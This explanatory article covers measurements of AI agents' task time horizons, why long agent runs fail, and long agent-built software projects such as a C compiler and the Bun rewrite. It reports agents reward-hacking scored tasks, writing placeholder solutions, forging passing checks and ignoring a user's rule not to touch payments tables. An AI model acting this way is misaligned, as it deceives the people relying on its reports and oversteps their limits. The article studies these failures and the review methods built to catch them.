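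Much of the change came from revised estimates for models that had not changed. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had changed its testing software at the same time, but found that this explained only a small share of the difference.

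The first five rows of this table come from Time Horizon 1.1 and predate the March 2026 correction. The last row gives the figure from Planned Obsolescence.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
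| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals for neighbouring models overlap a lot, so the table is weak evidence of exactly how far one model is ahead of the next. It is much stronger evidence that the models of 2026 can do longer tasks than those of 2023.

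METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow roughly tenfold in a year, compared with slightly more than threefold at a doubling time of seven months.

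According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The change was overdue, but it makes the 27 hours hard to compare with the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If a change of tasks could raise GPT-5's horizon by 55%, some of the increase since February may be due to the new tasks rather than better models.

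A good fit to past data also doesn't show how the trend will continue. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes of trend to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that all four fitted about equally well, though their forecasts differed greatly.

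### Errors in the human times

Time horizons can only be as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate them. Nguyen and Fithian found that for 29% of the 228 tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no timings from people or judged them invalid, for example because too few people had succeeded.

Counting only successful attempts also makes tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have needed longest may have given up. On the other hand, METR says that its times probably overstate what an expert needs, because the people it hires are new to each project, as a freelancer or new employee would be. Someone who already knew the project could work faster. These two errors have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

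ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much all this matters. METR's analysis treats every human time as exact. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the trend:

- Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation.
- Confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.
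- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

If METR has underestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon is too low by that factor, but the trend still holds. On a logarithmic chart, correcting the error would move the whole line up without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the November rate the correction would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

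This works only if the error is the same at every length. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias the public data can't rule out. The human times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones, so recent models' horizons would be too low and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

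### Tasks that take people longer but aren't harder for AI

METR's formula also assumes that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve. In their fullest model, every task i has a hidden difficulty θᵢ, which they estimate from the models' successes and failures:

θᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + task effect

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The family effect accounts for how similar tasks tend to be hard or easy together, and the task effect accounts for whatever is specific to one task. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

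In METR's suite, the line relating how long a task takes a person to how difficult it is for AI is close to straight for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is on average hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

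The leading models crossed that flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which had a horizon of an hour. Some of the rapid growth in that period therefore probably took little improvement in ability, and doubling times calculated from 2023 or 2024 include that growth. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential trend, and every leading model since then has had a horizon above 30 minutes, where the conversion between difficulty and human time looks more regular. They recommend publishing a plot of human time against AI difficulty with any future benchmark of this kind, especially as longer tasks are added, to show whether there is another flat stretch among them.

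### Running out of long tasks

To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had few. According to Planned Obsolescence, the suite contained 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. The fitted curve therefore depends on a handful of difficult tasks, most of which have only a guess for how long a human would take, and the confidence interval extends to 66 hours.

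When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. It addresses this problem mainly with the longer tasks in the November update.

A small number of tasks also makes a horizon easier to inflate. *How to game the METR plot*, written about the earlier suite, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes were enough to raise the result significantly. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity challenges and machine learning problems, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. The post argues that training on the kinds of task in the suite can lengthen a model's horizon without improving the model as much elsewhere. It doesn't claim that the companies are aiming at METR's chart, and suggests that they have other reasons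 to want these skills.

Still longer tasks may not solve the problem, because a task's length becomes less clearly defined as tasks grow. Planned Obsolescence points out that several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failed test, but they can usually split up a month of software work and do the parts at the same time. A project of several years may be many tasks of a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, provided other agents could divide up the work and keep good records.

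The post's author doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. The two times have been nearly the same for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they could be very different for a 600-hour job like the invented one.

The post also shows how hard it has become to check forecasts. In January its author gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026. After seeing the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the author expected more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure it. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is much closer to the January forecast but was measured on a different and harder set of tasks.

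### Cheating in scored runs

Agents sometimes get a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes tests of GPT-5 in which an AI system that reviewed the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. If nobody notices the cheating, the scoring program records a success, which can raise the model's horizon a lot when the task is among the few longest.

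METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search the runs for possible cheating. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. METR also tries to remove opportunities to cheat. For Time Horizon 1.1, it dropped 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring had errors.

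Reviewing runs is better than trusting the scoring program, but METR still can't learn from a review what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success gives credit for behavior the user wouldn't want. The programmer with the weekend job would probably prefer to count it as a failure.

### Tidy tasks and untidy work

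METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. Most jobs aren't like that. METR accepts this criticism. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and follow-up work found that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR's *Notes* include a similar finding from March 2026, that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The November update adds some research tasks that require a lot of judgment, and models did worse on them.

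Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how well their models do real internal work. For the same models, the length of task that a model can finish 80% of the time is 33 times as long in the extrapolations as in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as in Google's.

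The direction of this result is believable, but its size depends more on the extrapolations than on METR's measurements. Naam extends METR's chart with Epoch AI's index and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is almost as long as the highest 50% horizon that METR reported in November, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Real work also includes some requests that nobody could complete, which makes 80% success harder to reach however good the model is.

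METR's time horizon can be too low for work that is tidier than its tasks. Planned Obsolescence estimates that agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software projects, such as building a browser or a C compiler. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* cites METR's suggestion that results on MirrorCode, another coding benchmark, were unusually good because its tasks have precise, checkable specifications, because AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both. The post also used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on various properties, to see which ones predict difficulty for AI, and found that simple, measurable properties didn't describe the models' strengths well.

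The invented weekend job is one of the very tidy projects, because the agent can check its work against the old program at any time. The 12% chance from the worked example is therefore probably too pessimistic. METR has found that horizons in other fields show similar exponential growth but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

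### What a 27-hour horizon does not mean

METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person new to the project. A 27-hour task is therefore roughly what a freelancer who starts with little knowledge of the code could finish in three and a half working days. A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in that time. The horizon also differs from the agent's running time, and an agent might finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon.

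A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it isn't reliable on them. Its 80% horizon depends on the slope of its curve. It would be about two hours with the slope calculated above for Claude Opus 4.6, and about five hours with GPT-5's.

Even when a model's average success rate is 50%, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR examined GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore fix some failures, but on the third of tasks where it always failed, it would only cost more money.

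## Why long runs fail

The weekend agent takes 3,000 actions. Suppose it gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it never repairs a mistake, and a single mistake ruins the job. Its chance of success is 0.999^3000, or about 5%.

Now suppose that the agent makes just as many mistakes but catches and repairs 95% of them. Only one action in 20,000 then leaves a mistake behind, and the chance of success rises to about 86%. If p is the chance of a mistake on each action, r the share of mistakes that the agent repairs and n the number of actions, then:

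P(success) = (1 − p(1 − r))^n

To reach 86% without repairing any mistakes, the agent would have to make one twentieth as many, getting 99.995% of its actions right. Recovery therefore matters as much as accuracy, and with good tests it may well be easier to improve. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. In the failed runs they read, an older version of GPT-4 repeated failed actions more often than a newer model did.

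The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, that every action is equally risky, and that any unrepaired mistake makes the run fail. Real runs depart from all three assumptions, sometimes by a lot.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Similar reasoning might explain why success falls with length in METR's tests. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compares this to radioactive decay. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

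S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. With the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, this formula gives 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes or less.

Under the model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about three times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the data were. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's figures give a factor of 5.5 for GPT-5 and nearly 14 for Claude Opus 4.6. Even allowing for the doubts about METR's slopes, the 80% horizons are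 all shorter than the model predicts.

A ratio below 0.32 means that agents do worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than a constant failure rate predicts. The failure rate may fall as an agent gets further into a task, for example because the early decisions are the riskiest. A ratio above 0.32 would have suggested that the rate rises as mistakes pile up.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Its parameter k equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls during the task. k was significantly below 1 for every AI model and near 0.6 for most. It was about 0.37 for people, so a person would do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on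 very short ones.

Both columns of this table assume a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| Chance of success | Longest task with a constant failure rate | Longest task with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 hours | 200 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours 40 minutes | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |

METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull. Ord notes that the two curves' estimates of the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, can differ by a factor of 20, so neither is much use for work that needs 99% reliability.

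### Mistakes along the way, or tasks that are too hard?

Another explanation for the low ratios, which Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025, is that some tasks may be harder than others of the same length.

Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a constant failure rate on each kind. Its 50% horizon is 16 hours on the easy kind and one hour on the hard kind. Across all two-hour tasks, it succeeds 58% of the time. A single constant failure rate based on that result would predict 34% success at four hours and 12% at eight. The agent actually succeeds 45% and 36% of the time, because nearly all its successes on longer tasks come from the easy kind. The failure rate therefore seems to fall on longer tasks, even though it is constant within each task.

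Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is correct. When a model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the curve could result from a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within a task.

METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. If all the tasks near GPT-5's horizon had the same constant failure rate, all six of its runs would have had the same result on fewer than 7% of them, but METR reports that this happened on about two thirds. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post, treats a task's length as a difficulty score, like a chess opponent's rating. METR's result fits this model better than one that treats a task as a chain of equal steps.

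The programmer with the weekend job can catch occasional slips with more checking. But if part of the program is beyond the agent's ability, the programmer needs a better model or has to write that part by hand.

Zhao also used the repeated runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task, and found no sign that it falls and some signs that it rises for leading models. In METR's newer data, though, the signs of a rise disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps would be in a short one, and this assumption failed when Zhao tested it separately.

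### The same steps get harder in a longer task

In Zhao's experiment, a model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies and adds, taking the numbers for each step from two lists. Each result feeds into the next step. The 24-step version has the same steps as the first half of the 48-step version, so any difference on those 24 steps must come from the length of the task or the wording of the request.

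Zhao gave 100 such problems to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and ran each one eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did the same kind of problem with 48 and 96 steps, and its success rate on the first 48 was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer task. The longer lists of numbers seem to have been the largest cause of these drops, although they added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt.

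Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task. The error rate fell back to that of a short task. Splitting up a long job can therefore reduce mistakes if a person or program checks the intermediate result.

In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) tested seven open models on much longer repetitive work. They gave each model documents full of small, similar items and asked it to transform every item. The tasks were doing sums, sorting short lists of identifiers, looking up words in a dictionary and rearranging tables. Input and output together ranged from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 62.8% between the shortest and longest documents. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91% of items correct to 55%.

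At the longest length, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of 240 documents without an error and the next best model completed 11. Four of the seven models completed none. The agent that works through 20,000 invoices in an accounting department needs this kind of exact completion, since somebody has to find and fix its errors.

The models could mostly still perform the operations themselves. In the sorting task, they kept producing correctly sorted lists, but increasingly of the wrong identifiers, because they had lost track of their position in the input. Removing the line numbers made this worse, cutting accuracy on sorting and lookups by about two thirds at the longest length.

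Willette and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting and gave them no tools, whereas a competent coding agent would do most of these tasks with a ten-line script. The results apply better to work in which a model has to read the material itself, such as the customer letters in the invented sorting job. Dividing those 10,000 letters among 200 agents at least leaves each agent with only 50. Willette and colleagues recommend numbering the items, saving the output in chunks and breaking up complicated operations.

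### Where agents break down

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made tasks longer to find where agents start to fail. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent's repeated attempts don't make a task longer. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it, or by joining several short tasks.

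GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each attempted every set of tasks three times. As the tasks grew longer, success held steady or slipped gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few subtasks on websites and considerably later with operating systems and databases. The robot tasks went badly with almost any extension. Outside the robot tasks, the gap between the two models narrowed a lot after the drop because both were failing most of the time.

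With a fixed error rate, success would fall fastest at the start and more slowly afterwards. A plateau followed by a drop suggests instead that each added subtask also makes the others harder, much as Zhao found with the lists of numbers. Joining tasks also adds work, such as checking that the second task hasn't disturbed the result of the first. Both models date from 2025, so current ones can probably handle more subtasks before the drop.

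HORIZON also sorts failures by cause, using a language model that agreed well with a human expert on a trial set of 40 runs. About 72.5% of failures arose while the agent was carrying out the work, for example because it planned badly, misread its surroundings or built on an earlier error. The rest came from limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer, although their main breakdown compares fields of work rather than task lengths.

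Forgotten constraints are one form of goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its original instructions. In one HORIZON example, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables, and during a later clean-up the agent proposes deleting an index on them. The instruction is still in the context window, but the agent no longer applies it. Wang and colleagues classify this forgetting as rare in short tasks.

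An agent can ignore a rule it can still read. A better summary won't fix this, because the problem is different from compaction, where summarizing the agent's context can remove an instruction altogether. In the weekend job, the surest way to protect the payments folder would be to deny the agent permission to change it.

### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines in much more detail what agents do after going wrong. It covers 2,518 runs from existing benchmarks: 1,851 of computer use through a command line (averaging 33 steps), 565 of software engineering (28 steps) and 102 of biological data analysis (10 steps). The longest run had about 200 steps.

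Annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, meaning the first decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any solution. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never noticed that anything was wrong. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

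If the weekend agent repaired 30.5% of its mistakes instead of 95%, its chance of success would fall from 86% to about 12%. The comparison is rough, because the study counts rescued runs rather than repaired mistakes, and Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery findings as directional. But it shows that the 86% estimate depends heavily on the assumed repair rate.

Recovery from mistakes depended heavily on the kind of work. Software engineering agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved 72% of tasks, because failing tests and error messages showed them what to fix. Command-line agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, and had much less feedback on whether a fix had worked. These differences depended more on the task than on the harness. In the weekend job, the old program provides useful feedback of this kind.

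Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In command-line work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some mistakes follow others because later steps build on earlier errors. HORIZON describes an agent that forgets to exclude deleted records from a table and then reuses the table in every later analysis, which makes each result wrong for the same reason. An agent can also repeat a failed action, as when it keeps clicking a button that doesn't respond.

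However, clustering alone doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next. Hard tasks produce more mistakes throughout, so a wrong step also suggests that the task is hard. Pooling easy and hard runs would therefore make mistakes appear to cluster even if one didn't lead to another, much as pooling tasks can make a failure rate seem to fall.

Rahman and colleagues also gathered more direct evidence by having language models classify each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. The most likely starting points were false beliefs, memory lapses and wrong assumptions about the available tools, while invalid commands and repeated actions were mostly consequences.

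In about 43% of failed runs, the work went wrong gradually, and the annotators found no single decisive mistake.

### Finding the mistake afterwards

Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find where agents had gone wrong in failed runs. The best of them identified the exact first mistake in 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of command-line runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake also counted, the best scores rose to about half.

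Those runs averaged around 30 steps, about a hundredth as long as the weekend job. The models did better on the short biology runs, where the best score was 63.2%. Rahman and colleagues report that the models' errors were largest on the longest runs within each kind of work.

Judging whether a run had failed at all was easier, but the models made opposite errors. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software engineering runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine, so a programmer relying on it would waste time on false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the failures, which would lead a programmer relying on it to accept a lot of broken code.

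Specialised training seems to help. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion weights, on the annotated runs and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. With about five attempts per task, success on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, with about three attempts, it rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. Repeated attempts make sense for tasks that take minutes, but running the weekend job five times to get one good result is much more expensive. Catching the first mistake while the agent is still working would be more useful. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could do this, but these results don't test that, because Scout was choosing among finished attempts.

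### Visible failure, silent failure and unintended success

The weekend job can fail visibly or silently. In a visible failure, the new program won't start, or the agent reports that it got stuck. In a silent failure, the agent reports success and the tests pass, but the program calculates interest incorrectly on 29 February. The agent could also produce identical outputs by unintended means, for instance by having the new program pass every request to the old one instead of translating it.

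Agents clearly fail more often as tasks get longer. It is less certain whether a growing share of these failures are silent, the term Rahman and colleagues use for failed runs whose last step looked correct. They found that 84.1% of failed software engineering and command-line runs were silent. But most steps look correct even in a failed run, so a high figure is almost inevitable. It also includes runs in which the agent ran out of time without claiming success. The figure does show that the last step is a poor guide to whether the rest of the run went well.

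Late in a run, agents made more mistakes in checking their work and declaring it finished. This doesn't show that longer runs cause more silent failures, because agents also wrap up at the end of short runs. Length probably still matters, since in a longer run the final check has to cover more work and an early mistake has more time to spread.

The evidence suggests that unintended success comes more from weak checks than from long runs. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic test to catch them. Cheating can also start early, as it did in the program-rebuilding tests. A longer run gives an agent more chances to find a shortcut, but an agent may also cheat in a short run if the test is bad.

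## Long software projects and how closely people check them

### A C compiler in two weeks

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. Carlini wanted it to compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The agents worked in Rust, without internet access, and could use no outside code except Rust's standard library.

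The harness was simple. Each agent had its own copy of the code and claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder. When it finished the work, it merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file. The harness then started a new session with an empty context window. No agent was in charge. Most chose the problem that seemed the obvious next one, though Carlini gave a few agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code.

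Cursor had tried something similar with agents of equal status, and it worked badly. Carlini's version may have done better because the test suite gave agents hundreds of small, separate problems, so each could make progress without planning the whole project.

Most of Carlini's own effort went into those tests. Left alone, an agent would spend hours running the full set, so Carlini added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on each change. The agents wrote the code without help, but a person watched for recurring mistakes and built new tests to catch them.

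The approach stalled when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one enormous task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini's solution was a new test that used GCC, an established C compiler, as a trusted reference. It compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it didn't, the agent could move some of those files back to GCC and try again until it had narrowed down the fault. This let each agent work on a different bug.

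The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The agents produced 140 million tokens of output, roughly 1,400 for each of the 100,000 lines in the finished compiler. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

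It can't replace an ordinary compiler, though. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It fails on some projects, and its assembler and linker, the tools that complete the translation, were still buggy. On one family of processors, Linux needs a piece of start-up code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The agents' version was over 60 kilobytes, so the compiler uses GCC for that piece. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but mostly failed, because new work kept breaking features that already worked.

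Few projects suit unsupervised agents as well as this one. Other people had already written large test suites for C compilers, thousands of open-source programs could serve as further tests, and agents could use GCC to get the right answer whenever they needed one. Carlini says the check has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure two of the compiler's main weaknesses, which are that the programs it produces run slowly and that its own code is below an expert's standard.

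Carlini, a former penetration tester who looked for security holes in companies' products, came away uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison (2026), Lattner concluded that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming a job for AI, which makes design and stewardship more important.

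### Rewriting Bun

A much larger translation followed in May. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript outside a browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in unusual detail how agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so Sumner was testing his employer's product, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

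This project was about 13 times the size of the hypothetical weekend job, and Sumner prepared far more carefully than the programmer in that example. Sumner spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, had agents check the rules, and tested them on three of the 1,448 files. The full run still went wrong within two minutes, because agents sharing one copy of the code used Git commands that hid or discarded each other's changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

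At least two other agents reviewed the code each agent wrote. The reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They once caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

The agents made changes faster than anyone could have read them. Between midnight and 6 a.m. on 6 May, they committed 960 changes, about one every 22 seconds. The final version added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at one line per second, without sleeping, would have taken slightly longer than the rewrite itself.

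Sumner instead spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents' output for problems. When one appeared, Sumner changed the instructions that had produced it rather than fixing the code by hand. At one point, agents were writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

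In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely reports that the agents fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 one morning, working alone for part of that time while Sumner and the team slept. If all 64 agents ran the whole time, they did 736 agent-hours of work.

Sumner merged the new version, making it the main one, after it passed Bun's existing tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor. These tests contain about a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. Sumner confirmed that the tests actually ran and reports that the agents deleted or skipped none of them. The run cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the same work, and says that in practice nobody would have attempted it.

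The tests missed at least 19 faults, all of which Bun's developers have since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, a check written in Zig always runs, but the similar-looking Rust check is removed from the version users receive, along with any useful work done inside it. After the merge, Bun's developers completed 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous testing with unusual inputs. In July Willison found the Rust version inside Claude Code, apparently running on millions of devices.

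Gergely thinks others could repeat this if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely thorough set of tests, and are willing to spend a lot on tokens. Several companies have tried large rewrites of their own. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists GitHub's rewrite in Rust of the software behind its Copilot agent, which came to about 800,000 lines.

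A new product can't be checked against an old version. InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026) reports on a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang about ChatGPT's advertising product, for which agents wrote all the code. The team relied on several layers of tests, isolated environments and human review of batched changes. Even so, Yang listed sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents among the problems, and he advised other companies to adopt the approach gradually.

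### How long people leave agents alone

Most people who use coding agents supervise them far more closely. In a study of agent autonomy published in February 2026, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this period a turn, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from the holidays to more routine work. The invented 30-hour run is 40 times as long as a 45-minute turn.

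Turn lengths rose smoothly across model releases. If better models were the only cause, turn lengths should have jumped with each release. Anthropic takes this to suggest that users were also gaining trust and choosing more ambitious tasks, and that existing models could already handle more independence than people were giving them.

Users can turn on automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

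Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct a mistake (32%). As Anthropic acknowledges, these figures don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. An agent could ask many trivial questions and still delete the wrong folder.

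Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of 998,481 actions from 1 to 10, using data from customers who connect their own software to its models. The vast majority were low-risk. Among groups of similar actions, installing bug fixes on live websites averaged 3.6. The highest average was 6.0, for a group that involved stealing access keys, though Anthropic thinks many of those actions were security tests. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 3,000-action run would include 24 irreversible actions, though a job that only rewrites code should have fewer.

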